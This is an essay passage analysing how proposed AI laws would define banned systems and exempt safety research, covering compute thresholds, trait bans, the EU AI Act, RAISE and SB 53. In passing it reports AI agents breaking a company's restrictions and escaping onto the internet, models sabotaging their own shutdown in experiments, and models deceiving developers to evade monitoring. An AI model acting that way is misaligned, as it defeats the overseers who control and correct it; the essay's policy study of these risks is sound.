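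A lawyer could argue that a trait in such a weak model could not lead to superintelligence. That may be right, and it is hard to imagine a prosecutor pursuing a student over it. But university lawyers and funders would still have to go by the wording of the law, and with a 20-year maximum sentence, many would reject the research.

Suppose a company tests its newest model to find out whether it can break into computers. Testing may not count as development, so the pause may not prohibit it. But if the model succeeds, the company knows that it possesses a banned system, and its own test results are evidence of that. A company that avoids such tests might still be liable, because ignoring a known risk may be reckless. Even so, the law would make some companies reluctant to test thoroughly, and an outside evaluator might hesitate to hand over a bad result. The new department would already supervise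 the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the drafters could fix this fairly easily by giving a developer a fixed period to report a finding and deal with it before any penalty applies.

A medical AI that reads mammograms does not trigger the rule. It may be better than any radiologist, but only in one domain, and it has none of the traits. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and Roll Call reports that he is enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. Other medical systems are less clearly exempt. A tool that designs new drug molecules may also help someone design a chemical weapon, and a hospital assistant built on a frontier model inherits both that model's training computation and its ability to write exploits.

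The trait list causes most of this trouble because it largely doesn't specify how capable a system must be to count. The word "greatly" sets a vague threshold for accelerating research. As Roll Call describes it, the trait of deceiving humans has no threshold, and practically any chatbot can write a convincing lie. A drafter who wanted to keep the list could specify a test and a minimum score for each trait, and exclude models too weak to do harm with it.

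### The objections and the sponsors' case

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use, citing a September press release in which the sponsors said today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both traits. Whether AI already "greatly" accelerates research is open to debate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that AI's contribution to research explained most of the speed-up. But as Schlangen points out, the bill covers a system that automates research whether or not it "greatly" accelerates it.

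That reading seems right, but it is an objection only if the sponsors meant to exempt today's models, and they may not have. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited recent cases in which AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked into other companies' systems. By this account, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own in July and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors add that all three companies once promised to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards. On this view, a law has to act on what systems could do, because the damage may be irreversible once a system has done it.

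Some people who work on safety agree. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes one supporter of the bill who is a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems team. The bill was unlikely to pass Congress and has not become law.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, opposes the bill although he has long called for an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) called a permanent ban on all research into superhuman AI too broad and said the United States would fall behind if it adopted one alone. He also thought the proposal was naive about benchmarking and open to abuse by authoritarians, who could manipulate the rules. He was writing on 3 September about the first summary, and the later definition is somewhat narrower. His point about benchmarks still holds, because a government that chooses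 the tests could pick ones that particular companies would fail.

Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, which would let developers keep building narrow tools, as well as systems significantly below the current frontier in software development, cyber and autonomous abilities. They could build anything more capable only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they have enough alignment, control and oversight. Marcus likes this because it gives companies a reason to do safety research, which a permanent ban does not.

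Aguirre's threshold also rises automatically, because "the current frontier" advances whenever the authority approves a stronger system. But nobody yet knows how to show with high assurance that a highly capable system is under control, so in the near term the authority might approve nothing and the two versions might prohibit much the same things. Aguirre's is still clearly better for safety researchers, because a team studying shutdown resistance in a small model is far below the frontier and could continue without asking anyone.

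### Kind of activity

A rule can also apply to what people do, regardless of the model they use. The activity that worries people most now is AI research done by AI. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "pace" it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls that word vague in a report and proposes a definition.

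Under the proposal, experts would first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Only a company that passed a threshold would get incentives to move computing power and staff out of that kind of research. It could move them into bringing existing AI to more users and building new applications, or into making further automation safer. The safety work could improve the models or prepare society for them, for example with better defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses.

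IFP expects that AI could still improve much faster under such a scheme than it does today. It wants any measure to target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage. But it leaves the thresholds for later, and doesn't settle whether they should depend on the speed of the research or on the abilities the research is meant to produce. A drafter can use the report's structure but would have to set the thresholds.

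In November, Casar called for a blunter rule, a ban on *recursive self-improvement*, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" on this alone would be an important priority for the new Congress and might win Republican votes. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but Reason notes that the Act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

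Representative Ro Khanna planned a third version, the Human Control Over AI Act. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, it would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Employees who disable safeguards, logging or kill switches would face criminal penalties. Khanna drew on talks with METR, MIRI and Palisade Research, a nonprofit known for experiments in which models sabotage their own shutdown. Read literally, the ban could cover those experiments. The penalty for disabling safeguards could also apply to the OpenAI staff who trained gpt-oss in a harmful direction to see how dangerous it could become.

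Activities are harder to measure than computing power. An inspector would need to see code, logs of what the agents did, and how much of the company's computing power they used, and would depend heavily on what the company chose to declare. A definition based on activities may last longer than a computing threshold, but it also becomes outdated. When AI writes most of a laboratory's code, "automated research" covers routine work, and "greatly accelerate" means little unless the rule specifies a baseline year.

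### Safety work done by AI agents

AI agents already do some safety research. IFP cites an experiment in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement on an open problem in AI safety, while two human researchers achieved 23% with a similar amount of time. A rule on automated research could stop such work, depending on its wording.

The Institute for Progress proposal mostly would not restrict safety research, which is one of the areas where a company is supposed to redirect the resources it withdraws from risky automation. Somebody would have to check that work labeled safety research really is, because the company would have an obvious motive to mislabel its other projects, and an agent that can run safety experiments can usually also run experiments on making models more capable.

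The Act's trait list covers systems with the *capacity* to automate AI research, so it would ban an agent good enough to be useful in a safety laboratory, even if the agent only ever did safety research. Casar's skinny bill would have the same effect if it copied that language. If the bill instead banned building better AI, the result would depend on whether a more honest model counts as better.

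A drafter could avoid much of this by basing the rule on whether AI systems use the results to change themselves or their successors. Suppose agents find a way to make a small open-weight model more honest. The agents are no more capable afterwards, and nothing feeds back into the next round of work. Now suppose they use the method to train their own successor, which takes over the research and trains another. This loop is what people mean by recursive self-improvement. A ban could apply when an AI system makes substantial changes to itself or its successor without a person approving each round. It would cover the second project but not the first, even though both are safety research. To keep approval from becoming a formality, the rule would need to say what the person must review.

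### Size of the developer

Revenue and spending are the easiest triggers to measure, because companies already track them. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office defines "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" separately, which lets a law put heavier duties on large developers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI makes the same distinction and puts the line at $500 million in annual revenue. Khanna's agency would focus on models from four named companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

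A revenue threshold exempts universities, nonprofits and start-ups, whatever they are working on. It covers every safety team at a large company, even if the same experiments would be unregulated at a university. It also exempts some developers it probably should cover, such as a new laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has no revenue because it has nothing to sell. A spending threshold would suit that case better.

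As the industry grows, a fixed revenue threshold covers more companies, whether or not their models are dangerous. A fixed spending threshold instead misses more companies as training gets cheaper, because they can reach the same capability for less money. A list of named companies is accurate when written but needs correcting whenever a company merges or a new one catches up.

### Using more than one trigger

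The following table applies four of these triggers to the three projects and to a team of AI agents that makes a small model more honest. The revenue column uses California's figure.

| Project | Pause at 10²⁵ operations | Ban on precursor traits | Khanna's ban on self-improvement | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University study of shutdown resistance in a small model | Spared | Probably caught | Caught if the model changes its own shutdown controls | Spared |
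| Company's test of its frontier model | Caught if testing counts as development | Caught if the test finds a trait | Spared, but staff who disable safeguards risk prosecution | Caught |
| AI that reads mammograms | Spared | Spared | Spared | Depends on who makes it |
| AI agents making a small model more honest | Depends on the model that runs the agents | Caught | Spared unless the agents change themselves | Depends on who employs them |

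Some combinations of triggers work better than any single one. If the trait ban applied only to systems above a computing threshold, it would exempt the university study. S. 2938 combines triggers in this way. Its list of adverse incidents includes scheming, which the text on Congress.wiki describes as behaviour by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators. Researchers who study deception produce this behaviour deliberately, but a small model is exempt if the bill's duties apply only to advanced systems. The drawback is that a developer as efficient as DeepSeek could build a dangerous model below the threshold.

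Regulators could also use the triggers in sequence. Developers would have to test a model if their computing or spending, which they know in advance, passed a threshold, and the test results would determine the restrictions. If the threshold were somewhat too low, a company would run an unnecessary round of tests, whereas under a ban it would lose the whole project. Regulators could therefore set the threshold low enough to include efficient developers, and correct it every year as they see which models turn out to be dangerous. Only a clause about the purpose of the work could exempt the company safety team, which would otherwise fall under the rule at every stage because its models are large, its employer is rich and it tests for exactly the forbidden abilities.

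## Telling safety research from capabilities research

A rule that exempts safety research needs a test that an official or a university lawyer can apply. Drafters have five obvious candidates: the purpose the researchers state, the institution they work for, the method they use, the measured effect of their work on a model's general ability, and the artefact they produce, such as a dataset or a set of weights. It helps to try each one on the same four projects:

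- A company team trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback).
- A university group studies the inside of a language model to explain how it produces its answers, which is called *interpretability* research.
- An evaluator retrains and prompts a model to draw out dangerous abilities, then reports how dangerous it is.
- A student trains a small model to lie, to find out whether lie detectors notice.

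### Stated purpose

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines AI safety projects by their purpose, which is to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. It also says that there is no consensus in practice on what makes a topic AI safety. All four projects meet the definition, but so does a company's effort to make its chatbot give fewer wrong answers.

People also have reasons to misdescribe their purpose. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for presenting capability improvements as safety advances. According to the paper, researchers do this to appeal to funders, and companies do it to look responsible, especially under regulatory scrutiny. A legal exemption for safety research would give them another reason.

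A drafter can make purpose harder to fake by asking how the researchers will try to prove themselves wrong. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* argues that a safety claim has to hold in the worst case, so it should have to survive severe tests. A reviewer can check a research plan for such tests. The evaluator's project and the student's consist almost entirely of them. Basic training on human feedback only raises the average rating, so a team doing it would have to add a severe test. Interpretability research is often exploratory, and a reviewer who insisted on a severe test would reject some good work.

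### Institution

An official can easily check where a researcher works, but that is weak evidence of whether the work is safety research. Ren and colleagues describe a source of safetywashing they call "safety by association", in which people tend to treat a paper as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it. Their example is *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that are better than they are at a task. It is popular with safety researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Ren and colleagues argue that much of it has become work on getting better answers to maths and other questions.

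The student's project would pass this test at the UK's AI Security Institute, where Cooney and colleagues trained their 13 lying models, but fail at a university that isn't on the list. An employer's name is more useful for judging whether the researchers can keep a dangerous model secure.

### Method

A rule can use a list of methods to separate safety research from capabilities research when only one side uses those methods. Reading the internal activity of an existing model doesn't make the model any better, so a rule could safely exempt it. But evaluators draw out a model's hidden abilities by retraining it and prompting it carefully, and product teams use the same methods to get the best from a model, while criminals use them to remove its safeguards. Some safety experiments use ordinary training on unusual data. Learning from human feedback also has both safety and capabilities uses,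 so a list that names it would either exempt product teams or restrict safety researchers.

### Measured effect on general ability

Ren and colleagues wanted to replace arguments about what counts as safety with a measurement. They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none counted for more because of its units. Then they used *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of the scores along which the models differ most. If z is a model's rescaled score on a benchmark and w is that benchmark's weight, then

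capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, Llama-2 7B scored −1.86 and a tiny Qwen model scored −7.56.

The researchers then ran the models on safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always meant safer, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capabilities at that level measures little beyond how capable a model is. Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 0.4 low.

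| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, for oversight research (QuALITY) | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Fair treatment of groups in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks, prompts that get past safeguards | −0.31 |
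| Not repeating the user's opinions back (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks were closely tied to a model's general ability. Arguments about what a benchmark ought to measure were a poor guide to which ones these would be. For example, scores on one test of machine ethics rose with general ability while scores on another did not, because more capable models know more about morality but don't behave any better.

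By this measure, learning from human feedback looks like capabilities research, because the usual benchmarks for it mostly test ability. The weapons benchmark gives the evaluator's project some support, because building a more capable model does not by itself improve the score. The measure gives no result for interpretability or the lying model, because Ren and colleagues left out areas without a well-established benchmark.

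### Why a correlation can't classify a paper

The correlations compare different models. A paper usually takes one model and changes something about it, and the two comparisons can give opposite answers.

Ren and colleagues compared calibration with accuracy across language models. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Better Brier scores had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, so an official who used this correlation to classify papers would label any paper that improved the Brier score as capabilities research.

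A model that answers 70% of questions correctly but always gives 95% confidence has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95², or about 0.27. If a researcher trains it to give 70% confidence instead, without changing any of its answers, the score improves to 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The score improves because the model's stated confidence now matches its accuracy, although the model is no more capable than before.

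Conversely, a particular method could raise both a model's safety benchmark score and its general ability, even if the two correlate weakly across models. To classify a paper, a reviewer needs the same model's scores on safety and general benchmarks before and after the change. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will voluntarily keep to a norm of reporting these scores, because earlier norms faded, but a regulator could require it.

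Their 2024 study used models that are now old. Later work supports the general worry but gives reason to trust the numbers less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with tests of ability than with each other. Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and general ability didn't explain this pattern. A benchmark's scoring format often mattered more than its subject. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks, given to 134 models, measured three separate things, so safety may not be a single quantity that can be compared with capability.

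The choice of models can also change the result. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models correctly recognised harmless behaviour by an AI agent. This rate correlated at 0.85 with scores on a standard knowledge test across the first nine models, but at only 0.16 across 20. If a law defined safety research by such a correlation, adding a few models to the sample could reclassify a whole field.

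Even a good before-and-after test measures only the work's direct effect on one model. It doesn't show whether the work makes AI more profitable or gives somebody else an idea, and researchers have argued most about those indirect effects.

### The dispute over learning from human feedback

Paul Christiano, who helped develop learning from human feedback at OpenAI, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) against safety researchers who thought it had done more harm than good. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people judge what a system does and train it towards what they like. He expected the basic version to have problems, for instance when people can't tell whether an action is good. But before 2017 most researchers he talked to weren't interested in its deeper problems, because they thought that learning from expensive human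 judgements was impractical. A working version gave those researchers something to study and fix.

He thought the downside was small because other people would have developed the method anyway, and training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. His "wild guess" was that his work on human feedback and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also thought that holding back useful methods would make people underestimate AI for longer and lead to faster, more abrupt progress later.

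Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this hard to believe just after ChatGPT's success. He thought human feedback was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had affected the industry as much as an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities research would have. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

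Christiano and Habryka moved closer to agreement in the comments on Christiano's essay. Habryka said he was comparing the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of 2% to 5%, and guessed that it would bring human-level AI forward by a week or two. He put the effect of releasing ChatGPT at all at one to four weeks. Habryka still thought the money would do three to five times as much harm as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general AI.

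The remaining disagreement was mostly about how well a chatbot would have sold without human feedback. Nobody could have settled that by reading the original research plan. An official judging the proposal in 2017 would have lacked Christiano and Habryka's knowledge of the field and their years of hindsight. Even if Habryka was right about the harm, someone would still have to weigh it against the safety work that the method made possible.

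Christiano wrote that improving human feedback isn't automatically alignment research, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. He favoured work on cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out, or where human judges can't easily check its answers. A drafter could use that distinction to exempt research on where human feedback fails without exempting every improvement to a chatbot.

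### The dispute over publishing interpretability research

Interpretability research can contribute to capabilities because engineers can often improve a model once they understand it, though it seems safer than work that changes the model directly. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) described three ways this could happen. Making a model easier to understand might also make it more capable, although they knew of no case. A finding might inspire someone else's design. Better tools might let developers see sooner whether a training run was working.

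The designers of H3 and Hyena, two alternatives to the transformer, drew on Anthropic's research into *induction heads*. These are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and continue it in the same way. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* notes that the H3 design needs less computing to handle long texts, but argues that neither the H3 paper nor the Hyena paper is likely to bring advanced AI much closer.

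Hobbhahn and Chan did not find the record very reassuring. They suspected that interpretability had contributed little to capabilities because it wasn't yet good enough to contribute much to anything, and that its usefulness for safety and capabilities would grow together. Potts gives some support for this in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, where he says that close study of transformers' attention mechanisms has led to numerous fundamental improvements. He wants more methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, so some researchers are aiming for the capability gains that others consider a side effect.

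Hobbhahn and Chan proposed deciding how widely to share research based on its risk. Researchers would first show work with high potential for capabilities to a few people they trust, and would publish low-risk work widely. An intermediate option was to post on a specialist forum, where a larger share of readers care about alignment. Hobbhahn and Chan thought basic insights into how neural networks work were the riskiest kind of result. Tools for detecting something inside a model seemed less risky to them, and they saw very little risk in another example of a known mechanism.

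The researchers consulted disagreed about secrecy. Neel Nanda opposed it and thought newcomers worry about this far too much. He would ask whether a result directly helps a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. Stephen Casper pointed out that methods for making models interpretable often make them less capable, and said that work too risky to publish is often better left undone. Another contributor expected that anyone who understood models well enough to detect deception reliably could probably also make them much more capable, and wanted confidential channels in place before that happened.

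Nanda's question suits a reviewer because it concerns a particular result. Most interpretability papers would pass easily, but the few that wouldn't may matter a great deal, and their authors may not recognise them in advance.

### The artefact

Officials can examine artefacts directly and treat the parts of a project differently. The evaluator produces a report, some prompts and a retrained copy of the model. The report can be public even if the copy must be kept secure or deleted. The student produces a small model that is bad at lying, which is of little use to a criminal who could ask any chatbot to write a lie.

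Deception research can also produce harmful artefacts. Christiano wanted researchers to create laboratory examples of failures that could eventually be catastrophic, such as an AI system that behaves well until it can seize an advantage. One commenter on his essay objected that the most realistic examples would need some of the same abilities as a dangerous future system, so building them would advance capabilities. This is a fair objection to training a strong agent until it learns to scheme by itself, but it hardly applies to training a small model to repeat false answers.

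A team working on human feedback produces a more useful assistant and the code to make others like it, which a company would want whatever the team's motives. An interpretability group often produces only an explanation, so someone drafting a restriction would have to judge the idea itself.

The main drawback is that the artefact doesn't exist when the researchers apply for permission, so an official has to rely on their plan and check the result later.

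### Whether reviewers would agree

Most of these tests require somebody to read a proposal and judge it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how well people and models judge safety proposals, but the task was to pick the better of two proposals. Every proposal was meant to be safety research, so the results don't show how well anyone can separate safety research from capabilities research.

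Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Each researcher worked alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the scores. Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, which is about chance. Agreement was 68% among judgements that researchers were strongly confident in after discussion. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other experts agree with those labels 77% of the time.

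The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between scores mean little.

The human figures could be too pessimistic. A commenter on the *TASTE* post calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and a real review panel would take longer. Sorting safety research from capabilities research may also be easier than ranking proposals, since many capabilities projects are openly described as such. But 17% of the disagreements came from misreading the proposal, and 23% from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise.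 A reviewer predicting whether a safety method will also improve capabilities faces the same kind of uncertainty, and must also deal with applicants who want a particular answer.

Before relying on reviewers to tell safety research from capabilities research, a regulator could test how consistently they do it. It could give two panels the same 100 proposals, drawn from safety and capabilities teams with the names removed, and compare their answers. The regulator would have to account for chance agreement. If each panel labeled a random 90% of proposals as capabilities research, they would agree on about 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), so an agreement rate of 85% would be little better than chance.

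### A graded answer

All four projects pass on purpose, and the result on institution depends only on who employs the researchers. The other tests separate them better:

| Project | Method | Effect on general ability | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Shared with product teams | Usual benchmarks track ability; wider effect disputed | A more useful assistant |
| Interpretability | Mostly distinctive | Usually none directly; a few findings inspire new designs | An explanation or a tool |
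| Drawing out dangerous abilities | Shared with product teams and attackers | None on the released model | A harmless score and a dangerous copy |
| Small lying model | Ordinary training on unusual data | Probably none, and easy to check | A weak model of little use to criminals |

The work on the small lying model is clearly safety research. So is the evaluation, provided that somebody guards or deletes the altered copy. Most interpretability work is also clearly safety research, although an occasional basic discovery is harder to classify. Learning from human feedback would count as both safety and capabilities research even under a better definition.

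Some research is hard to classify as safety or capabilities work, which is a good reason to avoid a yes-or-no test. MIRI's draft treaty already divides restricted research into monitored and forbidden work, but a drafter could add milder steps for uncertain cases. The lowest grade might require only the short assessment of possible misuse that *Misalignment or misuse?* recommends for alignment papers. A middle grade could let the research go ahead but restrict a particular artefact, such as a model that an evaluator has altered. Only projects with a large measured gain in general ability, or a finding that could change how developers build models, would need a full review before researchers scaled them up or published.

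Grading also makes mistakes less harmful. If a reviewer misjudges the student's project under a yes-or-no rule, the student loses the project, while under a graded rule she might have to fill in another form or keep her model offline. The grade can also change as the work does. A new way of using human feedback could start in the lowest grade on a small model and move up if before-and-after tests showed that it was making larger models more capable. Companies would still try to get their work into the lowest grade, so the regulator would need to check a sample of projects and publish its reasons when it changed a project's grade.

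## Writing exemptions and legal protection for researchers

After defining safety research, a drafter has to write the clause that protects it. Existing rules exempt certain kinds of institutions, exempt certain kinds of activities, or ban everything except projects that an official approves individually. People who test another company's model need more protection than this, because the laws the company could use against them aren't AI safety laws.

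### Exempting universities

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires developers of the largest models to publish reports on them and tell the state about serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Section 1426 Exceptions* (New York State Senate, 2026) exempts "accredited colleges and universities in New York state" to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing to the state's universities.

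For now the exemption has little effect, because the Act applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the efficiency of Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, a university with 1,000 of the same chips would need about nine years to reach that threshold. The definition also seems to include only the computing that a developer uses itself, so a student who retrains someone else's frontier model for an afternoon probably isn't covered.

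The exemption would matter a lot if a university ever trained a model that large, because the heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Columbia and New York University each take in billions a year.

A New Jersey university that trained the same model and ran it partly in New York would have to comply, as would a nonprofit laboratory or a company's safety team. The clause does limited harm in a law about publishing and reporting, but it would do much more in a ban on dangerous traits. Under such a ban, a student at Columbia could legally train a small model to resist shutdown, while someone doing the same experiment at a nonprofit such as METR would risk prison.

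Companies could also try to use a university's exemption. If a company commissioned a training run at a university, the company would probably count as having initiated the training, which makes it a developer under the Act. If the university instead trained the model as its own research and a company licensed it later, the exemption presumably wouldn't cover the university's licensing business, but the company might have no obligations under the Act because it hadn't trained anything.

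### Exempting activities in the EU

The European Union's AI Act exempts research regardless of who does it. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8), as quoted by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. *Recital 25*, the official explanation of these exclusions, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that the Act should respect freedom of science and that product-oriented research is also exempt until release.

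A model built only for science can stay exempt as long as it has no other use. A company developing a product is also exempt, but only temporarily. Apollo Research lists experiments, pretraining and later training among the exempt activities.

The exemption for development ends when someone first makes the system available in the EU or first uses it for its intended purpose, which can happen inside a company. Apollo Research reads Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external, though it says some uncertainty remains about general-purpose models. On that reading, a company may lose the exemption for a new coding model when its engineers start using it for their daily work, before any customer sees it. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that testing in real-world conditions is outside the exemption even before either event. A hospital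 that uses an unfinished diagnostic system on its patients is therefore still subject to the Act, even if it calls the use an experiment.

Suppose a university group studies bias in hiring by building a model that ranks job applications. Article 2(6) exempts the model while the group uses it only for that study. If a company then buys the model and sells it to employers, the company has to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The earlier research remains legal, but the company may need records of the training data and tests that the researchers never kept, so a group that might sell its work should keep these records from the start.

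Giving the model away is harder to judge. Under the Act, supplying a model for free can count as making it available on the market if it happens in the course of a commercial activity. A university that posts a model for other scientists is probably not engaged in commercial activity, but it might be if a company is paying for the project.

The word "sole" excludes a lot of ordinary safety work. A company team that studies deception in a future product has a commercial purpose as well as a scientific one, so it has to rely on the exemption in Article 2(8), which ends at release. Conversely, a company could keep calling a system scientific while profiting from its output. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* warns that the boundary between scientific and commercial aims is often blurred and open to misuse.

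A researcher who loses the exemption doesn't always take on duties under the AI Act. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) notes that the Act places many obligations on providers, the people who develop a system and release it. A researcher who only sends questions to a released chatbot isn't its provider. Data protection and other EU laws still apply to her, whether or not she is exempt.

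### Protecting tests through definitions

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has no exemption for universities, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. Its definitions do protect some research. A developer must publish a report before deploying a frontier model, but giving the model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). A company can therefore send an unreleased model to outside evaluators without publishing the report first.

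The definition of a "critical safety incident" works similarly. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but not when it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. Without this exception, the company that tested most thoroughly would file the most incident reports and look the most dangerous. RAISE has both provisions too, and they probably help outside evaluators more than its university clause does, because they apply to everyone.

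A company could abuse the second provision by claiming afterwards that a real incident had been a test. Requiring a dated test plan can prevent most of this.

SB 53 also has special whistleblower protections, but they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They don't cover an outside evaluator who discovers the same danger. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

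In 2026 states gave outside auditors a larger role. Illinois passed a law modelled on California's, with mandatory annual audits of large developers from 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California created a state-recognised auditing framework through two other laws, AB 1405 and SB 813 (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). But auditors work with the company's cooperation, so neither change helps researchers the company hasn't invited.

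The missing university exemption would matter more under AB 1, a pending bill introduced in California on 7 December 2026. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the bill would rewrite SB 53, put evaluators inside companies and lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations. The university with 1,000 chips could then reach the threshold in about eleven months. However, Congress might temporarily override California's rules. *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (Newsweek, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

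### Permission case by case

The US government tried the third approach with biology. In October 2014 it paused funding for certain *gain-of-function* research, which makes a pathogen more transmissible or harmful. The pause covered influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The government stopped funding new projects and asked scientists with existing grants to pause their work voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could make an exception for research that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security.

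NIH first counted 18 affected projects and later 21. It eventually let 10 continue, five on influenza and five on MERS. The MERS work shows why exceptions were needed. Ordinary mice don't catch the disease, so researchers who wanted to test vaccines and drugs were adapting the virus to infect mice, which was a gain of function. Training a model to lie is similar, because researchers have to create the danger to test a defence against it.

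The first exceptions to the pause came after about two months. Scientists without an exception had to postpone or drop the disputed experiments until the pause ended in December 2017. The government then began reviewing risky proposals individually, but the process was not very transparent. In early 2019 *Science* reported that officials had approved two bird flu projects without announcing the approvals or publishing their reviews.

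Nearly half of the stopped projects passed a test of urgent necessity, which suggests that the pause was too broad, that officials applied the test generously, or both. The pause was also too narrow, because a funding pause doesn't stop privately funded research. Officials with this much discretion can favour famous laboratories, or refuse a project by never answering. Two months is a long time in AI research. Regulators who decide case by case should at least have to meet a deadline and publish their reasons, leaving out any dangerous details.

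Case-by-case permission still makes sense for a handful of very dangerous projects. It is a poor way to handle hundreds of student experiments.

### Why an exemption doesn't protect outside testers

Suppose a researcher at Columbia wants to know whether a company's chatbot will help someone plan a cyberattack. The RAISE exemption removes only her university's duties under RAISE. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the Act does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law", so the company keeps every legal claim it already had. Export law is also separate and has its own exclusion for fundamental research.

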